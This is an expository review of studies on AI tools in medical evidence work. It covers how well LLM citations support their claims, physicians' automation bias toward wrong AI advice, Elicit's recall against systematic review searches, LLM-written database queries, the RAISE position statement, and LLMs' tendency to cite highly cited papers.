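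GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions, each from a different web page. A third of the pages came from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, a third from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and a third from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Five LLMs then gave short answers with lists of web sources. GPT-4 split each answer into separate statements. For example, a sentence giving the rate of iron-overload disease among men and women with a certain gene variant became two statements, one for each sex. A program downloaded the cited pages, and GPT-4 compared each statement with every page its answer cited. A statement passed if at least one of those pages contained evidence for it.

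This rule is lenient because a statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even if its own footnote is wrong. The team chose it because some LLMs put a footnote after each statement while others list all their links at the end of a paragraph.

Three doctors also judged 284 of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while any two doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is more consistent than one doctor's. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors 81–88% of the time, and the doctors agreed with one another 83–88%. GPT-4 therefore judges support about as well as one doctor does.

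The LLMs date from January 2024:

| LLM | Web addresses that worked | Statements with support | Answers with support for every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 without search | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search nearly eliminated dead links, but three in ten statements still lacked support. Doctors reviewed 110 pairs of statements and sources that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and agreed with it on 105. Some of the failures occurred because GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers. Among the answers that did cite sources, roughly two thirds had support for every statement.

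How well citations supported the answers varied greatly with the kind of question. GPT-4 with search cited sources that fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions written from Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit. A single web page can often settle a question written from one. The Reddit questions were more open-ended, as many questions about individual patients are.

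### Newer models and word-for-word quotes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 mostly newer LLMs against a stricter standard than SourceCheckup's, which allowed the evidence to be anywhere on a cited page. The LLMs had to attach a word-for-word quote from the source to each claim, so that a clinician could check the claim without opening another document.

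The team used 222 questions that an LLM had written from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Every LLM received the same guideline sections for a given question, so differences in search ability could not affect the results. A program checked that each quote appeared in the cited section. Another LLM, which saw only the question, the claim and its quotes, then judged whether the quotes supported every detail. Finally, the team searched the same sections for better quotes. These are the results for six of the LLMs:

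| LLM | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims that the quotes fully support | Claims with full support after the search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

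Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted its source correctly, but its quotes fully supported little more than a third of its claims. 97.7% of its claims had at least partial support. For instance, a quote might confirm that a guideline recommends a drug but not the dose or age group in the claim. The evidence for the rest of a claim was usually in the same guideline section, so Opus 5 had mostly chosen quotes that were too short or too narrow rather than invented claims.

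About 7% of claims from the strongest LLMs still lacked full support after the extra search, close to the 8.0% of quotations in medical journals that Baethge and Jergas found to be seriously wrong. The comparison is rough because a claim could fail this test over a small detail. The task was also easier than ordinary use, in which a tool must find the right source among millions of papers. Zhang and colleagues mention another 2026 test, VeriCite, in which sources fully supported only a minority of the cited claims.

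### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, gives reason to doubt that readers notice when a citation does not support its claim. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

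Researchers in Pakistan tested the same tendency with an LLM between June and August 2025 in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, and had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult error-free advice from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All were free to ignore the advice and use ordinary references. About 70% consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

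Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the sound advice helped both groups equally, the gap on the three flawed cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

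In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in April 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. The radiologists worked alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The errors in the output were GPT-4's own rather than planted. Step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while the other two formats brought no clear benefit.

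When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the same wrong diagnosis 63–80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw the other two formats did so 25–31% of the time. These percentages are based on few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without GPT-4.

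Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helps physicians catch errors. That may be right, but GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The benefit of showing step-by-step reasoning remained when the team adjusted statistically for GPT-4's errors. It disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, although this also removed many of the cases in which help could make a difference.

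Two studies of other kinds of AI suggest that people find it hard to reject wrong advice even when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used advice from an AI tool to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for the tool's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, and the tool helped them correct a mistake in only 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly divided into high and low responders. Treatment results showed that both groups responded equally well, but the physicians struggled to learn this.

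### When wrong advice comes with sources

Physicians in the Pakistan trial saw no sources for the advice, and a source might have exposed the errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a RAG assistant they built for skin disease. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

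Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Part of the gain may have come from taking a second look at each question, since the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA. The citations were informative, however. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one passage supportive, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise.

The trouble appears when physicians and CORA disagreed:

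| Situation | No passage judged supportive | At least one passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always resisted it. Those who thought a passage supported it gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

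An overall error rate understates this problem. In the study, 23 of the 736 decisions (3%) went from right to wrong, but a tool can mislead physicians in this way only when they are right and it is wrong. That happened 48 times, and the physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of those cases, or about a third. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports 38 reversals among 560 assessments, but the 560 include assessments in which the tool was right, so the same caution applies.

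The figure of 8 in 23 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The study also cannot show that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. The physicians saw CORA's answer before they rated the passages, so those it had already persuaded may have read the passages more generously. Even so, the result suggests that checking the sources is not enough, because every physician had to assess every passage and many still accepted one that could not have established the answer.

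### What it takes to check a citation

Many people nevertheless treat visible sources as a safeguard. Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, describes its product as a search engine that always provides sources (Martyniuk and McNeil, *OpenEvidence*, 2026). *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* advises physicians to prefer tools that cite sources, but leaves them responsible for vetting those sources. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians rated tools on source quality and verifiability. United States rules for clinical software depend partly on whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation.

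*When fluency outpaces provenance* says that such a review requires the reader to find out whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision at hand. A working link shows only that the source exists. To check the sentence about drug A, the doctor would have to get past any paywall, find the results on heart attacks, look up the patients' ages and see whether the researchers assigned the drug at random. If the claim appeared only in the introduction, the doctor would have to open the paper cited there and start again. The doctor would still need to decide whether the patients in the study resembled the one in the clinic.

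The CORA study gives a rough lower limit on how long checking takes. Chanda and colleagues expected physicians to spend 20 to 30 minutes on the 16 questions, or 75 seconds to just under two minutes per question. That included answering the question, but the physicians had at most five passages to read, already on screen with the relevant sentences highlighted. Finding the evidence in a full paper would normally take longer. In SourceCheckup, GPT-4 with search made about six statements per answer. Even at one minute per statement, a doctor with three minutes between patients could check only about half of them.

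Interviews suggest doctors vary in what they check. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described comparing an answer with their own knowledge, rereading it, or challenging the LLM with further questions. One Dutch doctor said "you have to use your own gut". Others looked at the references, and one preferred the search tool Perplexity because it lists them. These doctors considered how reliable the source was, which is sensible but does not show that the source supports the claim.

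German trainees in general practice gave similar accounts in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Most insisted that the decision remained theirs, and most had met incorrect or invented output. Three recalled a case in which an LLM's answer had nearly had a strong influence on them. Interviews record only what doctors remember and are willing to admit. Researchers would need click records to learn how often doctors open a source, and the companies that run the tools are best placed to collect those records.

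Making citations easier to check might help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine's output as it becomes harder to verify. A well-chosen quote beside each claim would spare readers most of the searching, but they could still mistake a relevant passage for proof. Chanda and colleagues therefore also propose tools that warn when retrieval was weak and indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject.

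### NOHARM and the advice that is missing

A doctor who checked every citation could still miss an urgent test that the answer left out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured such omissions as well as harmful recommendations. The team, which is separate from the one behind SourceCheckup, later extended the study with evaluations from April to June 2026.

The study's 100 cases were adapted from written requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action with a score of 7 or more counted as an error of omission, and recommending one with a score of 3 or less counted as an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

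The main comparison covered 20 LLMs and four RAG tools made for clinicians. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9–24.6% of cases, while doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical RAG tools had the lowest error rates.

These figures describe what could happen if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan, so they do not mean that up to a quarter of patients would suffer severe harm. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it but did not state it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. The team did not evaluate citations, so the clinical tools' good results are not evidence that the cited sources supported their answers.

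The study also included a randomised experiment with 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, including AI. They did better when they could use AI, but still scored below leading LLMs working alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 suggested many appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. Adding all of its suggestions to the physicians' own ideas would have produced plans that scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice. Warnings to distrust AI could therefore protect physicians from wrong advice and still make their plans worse, if the warnings also led them to discard more good advice.

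## Elicit compared with systematic review searches

Systematic reviews are a good way to measure what an AI literature assistant leaves out, because a review team spends months assembling a list of relevant studies and researchers can check how many of them the tool finds. Elicit's reported recall rose from 17.6% in 2023 to 95% in 2026. Both the product and the tests have changed a great deal since 2023, so the increase may not be due to improvements in the product alone.

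### How an information specialist searches

Many review teams employ an information specialist, a librarian trained in database searching. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, note that these specialists can spend weeks on complex Boolean queries. In one common method, the specialist identifies the main concepts in the question, collects synonyms for each and refines the query by hand. A simplified query for trials of dust mite control in asthma might be:

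`(asthma OR wheez*) AND ("dust mite" OR dermatophagoides) AND (random* OR placebo)`

The asterisk stands for any ending, so `random*` finds both "randomised" and "randomly". *Dermatophagoides* is the mites' Latin name. A paper must match at least one term in each pair of brackets.

The specialist adapts the query to each database and logs the exact wording and the date so others can repeat the search. Reviewers then screen the titles and abstracts, and read the full text of the papers that remain. They also check the reference lists of the included studies and newer papers that cite those studies. For a Cochrane review of vasodilators (drugs that widen blood vessels) in women having fertility treatment, the team searched nine databases as well as trial registries and reference lists. It screened 347 records and included 48 publications.

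Elicit starts from a question in plain language. In early 2025 it searched Semantic Scholar, selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant and proposed screening criteria that the user could edit. It then scored each paper against the criteria and included those above a cutoff it set itself. Users could see the criteria and scores, but not a search query that someone else could rerun.

### The 2025 comparison

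In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) used this version of Elicit to repeat the searches for four recent reviews. Golder had worked on two of them, and an experienced information specialist had run their searches. These were an umbrella review (a review of reviews) on the harms of vaping in young people and a scoping review (which maps the available research) on the cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes in the UK. The other two were the fertility review and one on breast reconstruction after mastectomy. Lau and Golder took both from Cochrane because its reviews tend to be of higher quality.

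The researchers used the Review mode of Elicit Pro, the top subscription plan, between 24 February and 11 March 2025. For each review, they turned its question into a query and adjusted Elicit's screening criteria to match the review's. They also asked the review's authors whether any additional papers Elicit found would have qualified.

Which LLM Lau and Golder tested is uncertain. They name GPT-3, but Kung does not name a model in *Elicit* (2023), the product review they cite for this.

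| Review | Eligible publications | Recall: Elicit | Recall: original search | Precision: Elicit | Precision: original search | Found only by Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 58 | 27.6% | 96.6% | 42.1% | 14.7% | 2 |
| Physical activity | 51 | 25.5% | 98.0% | 43.3% | 1.0% | 1 |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 69.2% | 92.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 35.6% | 91.1% | 35.6% | 0.7% | 4 |
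| Average | – | 39.5% | 94.5% | 41.8% | 7.6% | – |

The original searches were bound to score well on recall, because the list of eligible publications consisted of those they had found plus any that Elicit added. Studies that both missed were not on the list, so the true recall of both may be lower.

Lau and Golder measured precision at different stages for Elicit and the original reviews. For the original reviews, they divided the number of included publications by the number of all the records that people had screened, but for Elicit they divided by the number of papers left after its automated screening. Only about 5–8% of the 500 papers that Elicit retrieved for each review were eligible, close to the average for the original searches. Elicit's search was therefore no more precise than a specialist's, and its high precision came from its automated screening.

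Elicit missed 125 of the 206 eligible publications, mostly during the search. Of these, 91 were not among the 500 papers that reached screening, and screening rejected the other 34. Semantic Scholar contained 76 of the 91, so Elicit usually had access to at least a record of the missing paper but ranked it too low.

Elicit's screening was also inconsistent. In the physical activity review, it accepted nine papers published before 2015 although the criteria excluded them. It also treated two copies of one paper as separate studies, gave them scores of 4.1 and 4.8, and included only the higher-scoring copy. In the breast reconstruction review, it rejected an eligible study with a score of 4.8 but accepted others with the same score.

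Even so, Elicit found 11 eligible publications that the original searches had missed. None of the four additional fertility trials was in MEDLINE, the core of PubMed, or Embase, another large medical database. The additional physical activity study was in PsycINFO, which the team had searched, but the specialist's filter for economic studies had removed it.

Lau and Golder conclude that Elicit could not replace a traditional search, which should reach a recall of at least 90%, but could be a useful supplement. They recommend it for preliminary searches, for estimating the cost of a review and for an additional search at the end. Their results support this advice. Elicit's four lists contained 191 papers, of which the reviewers already had 70. Checking the other 121 would have yielded 11 more eligible publications, a much higher proportion than most database searches yield.

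### Elicit's 95% recall

Lau and Golder describe an earlier test by Bernard and colleagues, in which Elicit found three of the 17 studies (17.6%) in an umbrella review in April 2023. By the same calculation, Elicit found 24.0–66.7% of the studies in Lau and Golder's four reviews two years later, which suggests some improvement, although the topics differed.

Elicit has changed considerably since then, adding ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US trial registry, in July 2025 and keyword searches of PubMed and the registry in October 2025, according to the company's blog (Elicit). *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues at Elicit and the drug company Pfizer, reports a mean search recall of 95.0% across 888 Cochrane reviews. For most of these reviews, the search found every study on the list.

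Tang and colleagues' test was easier than Lau and Golder's in several ways. The 95.0% covers the search alone, before screening. The equivalent figure for Lau and Golder's reviews is about 56%, so the gap is smaller than it first appears. Tang and colleagues counted only studies with a DOI, which leaves out some of the obscure reports that are hardest to find. They used the title of each finished review as the query, which often describes the included studies closely. The reviews were also smaller, averaging about eight countable studies.

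The abstract does not state how many results the search returned. Elicit let users screen 500 papers in early 2025, while its current product gathers up to 40,000. If the test counted several thousand results per review, much of the increase in recall could come from longer lists. Still, 888 reviews is a far larger sample than four, and such a large gain probably reflects some real improvement. An independent test with a stated list length would show how much the search itself has improved.

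Elicit no longer presents its semantic search, which matches papers by meaning, as sufficient. When it announced support in 2026 for PRISMA 2020, a widely used reporting standard for systematic reviews, the company acknowledged that semantic search is less transparent and reproducible than keyword search. It recommends running keyword searches first, then using semantic search to find papers they missed. Lau and Golder give similar advice, but Elicit now offers both types of search.

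### Screening and data extraction

The evidence for automated screening is stronger. Tang and colleagues reconstructed MEDLINE searches for 108 Cochrane reviews and had Elicit screen the resulting abstracts. It kept 96.9% of the eligible papers and removed 92.5% of the ineligible ones. At those rates, the physical activity team could have cut its 4,868 records to about 410 and lost one or two of its 50 included studies.

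Elicit reports that an earlier version kept 93.6% of relevant papers but removed only 62.8% of irrelevant ones, even though the test left out irrelevant papers that looked too much like relevant ones. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* supports the general approach. In its tests, small LLMs could keep every relevant record and still save reviewers a lot of work, although they let through many irrelevant papers.

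Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, are more cautious. They had GPT-5 and ASReview, a specialised screening program, rank abstracts from various Cochrane reviews. Both ranked some of the included studies low, so Sung and colleagues conclude that people still need to read every abstract. Reading them all is the safest policy, but people also miss studies. Elicit cites a sensitivity of 98% for pairs of human reviewers, only slightly above its own figure. Using Elicit as one of two reviewers would save work without leaving the final decision to it.

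Elicit also extracts details from papers and puts them into tables. Tang and colleagues report 95.6% accuracy for details of methods, participants and interventions, but this figure does not cover trial results, which determine a review's conclusion. The company cites a randomised trial in which 1.0% of the data points Elicit extracted were hallucinated, a rate similar to that of experienced reviewers. However, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found that Elicit's extraction matched the human reviewer's in only 20.7% of comparisons and contained more information in 29.3%. In the remaining half, the two agreed only partly or differed. The differences are not necessarily Elicit's mistakes, but someone has to check them.

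### Chatbots and deep research agents

General chatbots have improved too. In the 2024 test on shoulder reviews, GPT-4 found 13.7% of the included papers. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues tested three newer chatbots with web search (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026). They took questions from 20 Cochrane reviews published after the chatbots' training data ended, and asked each question as a patient, a clinician and a researcher, four times in each role.

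| Chatbot | Studies named per answer | Recall | Overlap between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 63.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37.0% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17.3% | 0.56 |

Recall depended heavily on the length of the answer. The reviews included 22 studies on average, so a chatbot that named four could not find most of them. The user's role had a smaller effect, with recall of 42.8% for researchers and 36.1% for patients. Across all 720 answers, 74.2% of the included studies appeared at least once. The studies that appeared in no answer had a median of 97 participants, compared with 195 for the others.

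Liu and colleagues told the chatbots not to use systematic reviews, which made the task harder and less like ordinary use. A doctor with the same question could ask for the Cochrane review and get a list of studies that experts had already assembled.

Deep research agents search for longer, but their recall can still be low. *ReportBench* (2025) compared their references with those of published survey papers. OpenAI's Deep Research found 3.3% of the surveys' references, partly because its reports cited only about ten sources each. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 20.9% of the papers experts had cited. Three newer agents reached at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers. These figures probably understate how well such agents would do on a clinical question, because survey authors cite papers for many reasons and rarely follow fixed criteria.

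A more specialised system did better. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a system that repeated a 2021 review of first treatments for advanced bowel cancer. The system found 22 of the original 29 trials and 17 other eligible ones. The seven it missed were absent from ClinicalTrials.gov. Some of the 17 may be newer than the original review, so the first team did not necessarily overlook them all.

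A systematic review has to select eligible papers as well as find relevant ones. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests this using 422 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies statistically. It mixes the papers they included with others that look relevant but break a rule, for example by studying the wrong patients. Higher recall in the first search did not reliably lead to better selection.

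There is less evidence of this kind for Undermind and Consensus, two other popular AI search tools. Booth's slides, *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification*, list a comparison with Google Scholar and a product review for Undermind. They also quote Farhad Shokraneh, an information scientist, who says that Undermind's automatic updates have found all the relevant new papers for his guideline projects so far. Tay praises Undermind and similar tools for the quality of their first 10 to 50 results but writes that "we are not talking about Cochrane-grade recall".

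### Boolean queries written by LLMs

An LLM can instead write the query and leave the search to an ordinary database. A specialist can then read, correct and log the query like any other. Wang and colleagues tested ten LLMs on about 70 review topics. The human-written queries had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 2.1%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest recall of the LLMs, at 65.5%, with a precision of 10.8%. Its queries returned fewer irrelevant papers but missed about a third of the relevant ones, which is a poor trade-off for a systematic review.

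In this design, an error as small as a misplaced bracket can make a query return nothing. An earlier study of the same topics reported recall of at most 15%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference between that result and their own to malformed queries, which they detected and had the LLM rewrite.

*Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) divided query writing into steps and tested the resulting queries on 81 reviews. Average recall was 62%, but 35 queries found every included study and 18 found none. In a later round, 62 queries found every included study and three found none. The test excluded queries that returned more than 1,000 records, although real reviews often need to search that broadly. Review teams could catch most complete failures by checking whether a query finds a few studies they already know.

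### Whether the same question returns the same papers

A saved Boolean query should return the same records each time unless the database has changed, but published searches are often hard to repeat because the reviewers left out a setting or a date limit. Better reporting can fix that problem, but it cannot make an AI search fully repeatable if the results vary when the user changes nothing.

Liu and colleagues measured this variation by dividing the number of included studies in both answers by the number in either. GPT-5.5 scored about 0.80, the score for two lists of nine studies that share eight. Gemini scored 0.56, the score for two lists of seven that share five. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes "markedly different reports" from the same deep research agent given an identical prompt more than once.

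Users who try to make up for this by asking again may keep seeing the same papers and wrongly conclude that no others exist. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that results had low consistency between users, and that one user's searches repeated many papers even when the user asked for additional ones.

Booth points out that Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all rely heavily on Semantic Scholar, so a paper missing from that index could be missing from all three. Searching PubMed or Embase would therefore be a more independent check than switching between these tools.

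### What the collections leave out

A paywall can leave a tool with only the abstract, which may not show that a study is eligible. Elicit's search missed 21 breast reconstruction papers. Semantic Scholar listed all of them, but only seven were open access, so paywalls may have contributed. In the physical activity review, all 22 of the missed papers that Semantic Scholar listed were open access, so paywalls cannot explain why Elicit missed them.

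Booth warns that AI search tools favor well-indexed and open-access work and can miss reports outside journals, such as those in the World Health Organization's repository. Journals in languages other than English face a similar problem when the main indexes don't cover them. The fertility team searched LILACS, a database of Latin American and Caribbean research, partly for this reason. Elicit returned three vaping reviews that were not available in English, so its collection includes some non-English work. But neither Lau and Golder nor Liu and colleagues measured recall by language, so the size of the gap is unknown.

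Trial registries can reveal studies that were never published in a journal, including trials that found no benefit. Elicit's registry search now covers more than 545,000 studies, which partly fills a gap in the version Lau and Golder tested. Registries are incomplete too, as the seven missing bowel cancer trials show. Review teams therefore need both registries and journal databases, whether a person or an AI tool runs the search.

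### RAISE and Cochrane's position

Four organisations that produce or support evidence reviews set out a shared policy in November 2025, the *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. They are Cochrane, JBI, the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence and the Campbell Collaboration. The statement adopts the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations, which cover both review authors and the companies that build AI tools.

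A review team may use AI if it can show that doing so will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity, and people must oversee its use. A vendor's average recall would be weak evidence for a particular topic, because Elicit's recall ranged from 25.5% to 69.2% across four reviews. The team could make a better case by testing whether the tool finds eligible studies the team already knows, and by running a conventional search alongside it.

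The team must also report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", which would include a tool that rejects abstracts or recommends studies to include. *PRISMA-S*, a 16-item checklist for reporting literature searches, already calls for enough detail to make a search reproducible. For a semantic search, a team can report the question, the date, the tool and the number of results, but another team that enters the same question may still get different papers. Lau and Golder considered this reason enough not to use Elicit as the main search method. Their objection still applies to Elicit's semantic search, but largely not to its newer keyword searches.

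In the joint statement, Flemyng et al. (2025) hold review authors accountable for the "content, methods and findings" of their review. If Elicit drops a trial that found serious harm, the review authors must answer for the omission, even if they could not see why the tool ranked the trial low.

The statement asks developers to publish clear information about their tools so that authors can judge whether to use them. Cochrane says it is working with some developers, including the makers of the review software Covidence, on how to do this. But Lau and Golder point out that RAISE has no legal force, and call for government regulation of AI tools. The four organisations can refuse to publish a review that breaks their rules, but cannot make a company disclose how its search ranks papers.

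## Which papers language models prefer to cite

An AI literature assistant that finds 50 relevant papers may mention only five. When an assistant repeatedly cites or recommends the same small set of papers, authors or journals, the result is called citation concentration. Trials with positive results attract more citations, so an assistant that favors highly cited trials would tend to make treatments look better than the full evidence does.

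An LLM can recall papers from its training or choose among papers that a search has retrieved from an index. Authors then decide which of its suggestions to cite. Citations are strongly concentrated when LLMs recall papers from training, but the concentration is weaker and less certain when they choose among retrieved papers. The main study of authors who use LLMs suggests that LLM use is associated with less concentrated citations.

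### Papers that LLMs remember

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the citations in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each gap. The papers contained 3,066 references and first appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their reference lists. GPT-4 had no search tool. The team ran the test five times and looked up every suggestion in Semantic Scholar.

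About 64% of the suggestions matched a real paper. The median citation count of these papers was 1,326 higher than that of the references the authors had chosen. The gap remained when the team compared papers from the same period and when it accounted for title length, number of authors and place of publication. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 produced similar results, although their training data may have included the 166 papers.

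Part of the gap arises because LLMs fabricate references more often when the real papers are obscure, and the team could count citations only for suggestions that matched a real paper. When GPT-4 invented a reference, the one in the original paper tended to have few citations. This makes little difference to readers, who are still left with mostly famous papers after deleting the fabrications.

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test by the same group, which included medicine. The group gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers from leading journals and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had, or 274,951 in total. About 43% of its suggestions matched a real publication. Of these, roughly 90% were among the most-cited 10% in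 their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the papers' own references.

This time the team checked whether fabrication explained the gap by comparing GPT-4o's real suggestions with an equal number of the most-cited references from the same paper. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations. *JAMA*, *Cell* and *Circulation* were among the ten journals that GPT-4o suggested most often, but not among the ten that the authors cited most often. *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, was only in the authors' ten. OpenEvidence searches for its sources, but its citations are also concentrated in a few journals.

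GPT-4o suggested references that were about as close in content to each paper as the authors' own references were. But 28.7% of the suggested references that existed came up for more than one paper, and the most recent publications were underrepresented. A doctor who asked a chatbot without search about dust mites and asthma would probably get trials that were relevant but well known, with few from the last year or two.

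Newer LLMs may choose references somewhat more like humans do. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues trained software to tell LLM-generated reference lists from human ones by the content of the papers. One version was right 83% of the time for GPT-4o and about 77% for the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Claude's lists were somewhat harder to distinguish from human ones. The test did not measure whether they were less concentrated on famous papers.

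LLMs also remember prominent people better. *Remembering unequally* (2026) found that LLMs were better at listing the co-authors of highly cited researchers, although results were more balanced in clinical medicine and parts of Africa. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues examined which of 100,000 physicists LLMs recognised. Recognition closely followed citations and was uneven across genders and regions. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found that even fabricated references tend to credit prominent authors.

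### Choices among papers that a search has found

Most AI literature assistants now search before they answer, so the LLM's memory of papers matters less. The LLM still selects which retrieved papers to mention, and its input may include their journals, authors and citation counts.

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested whether a paper's citation count, author details and place of publication affect whether LLMs recommend it. They gave eight LLMs 250 computer-science questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the best paper. They then asked again after swapping these details between prominent and obscure papers. The titles and abstracts stayed the same, but the recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases.

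Some of those changes were probably due to chance, because the LLMs ran on default settings, which let answers vary between runs. In a milder version of the test, the team only inflated the records of middling papers, and 21.7% of recommendations changed. Chance can hardly explain more changes than that, so the swap itself probably altered at least 17% of recommendations.

The content of the papers also mattered. With genuine details, the LLMs chose prominent papers 52.1% of the time, although these made up only 30% of the candidates. After the swap, this fell to 32.5%, while the share of choices going to obscure papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%, almost exactly their share of the candidates. If only prestige had mattered, the obscure papers would have done far better with the prominent papers' details.

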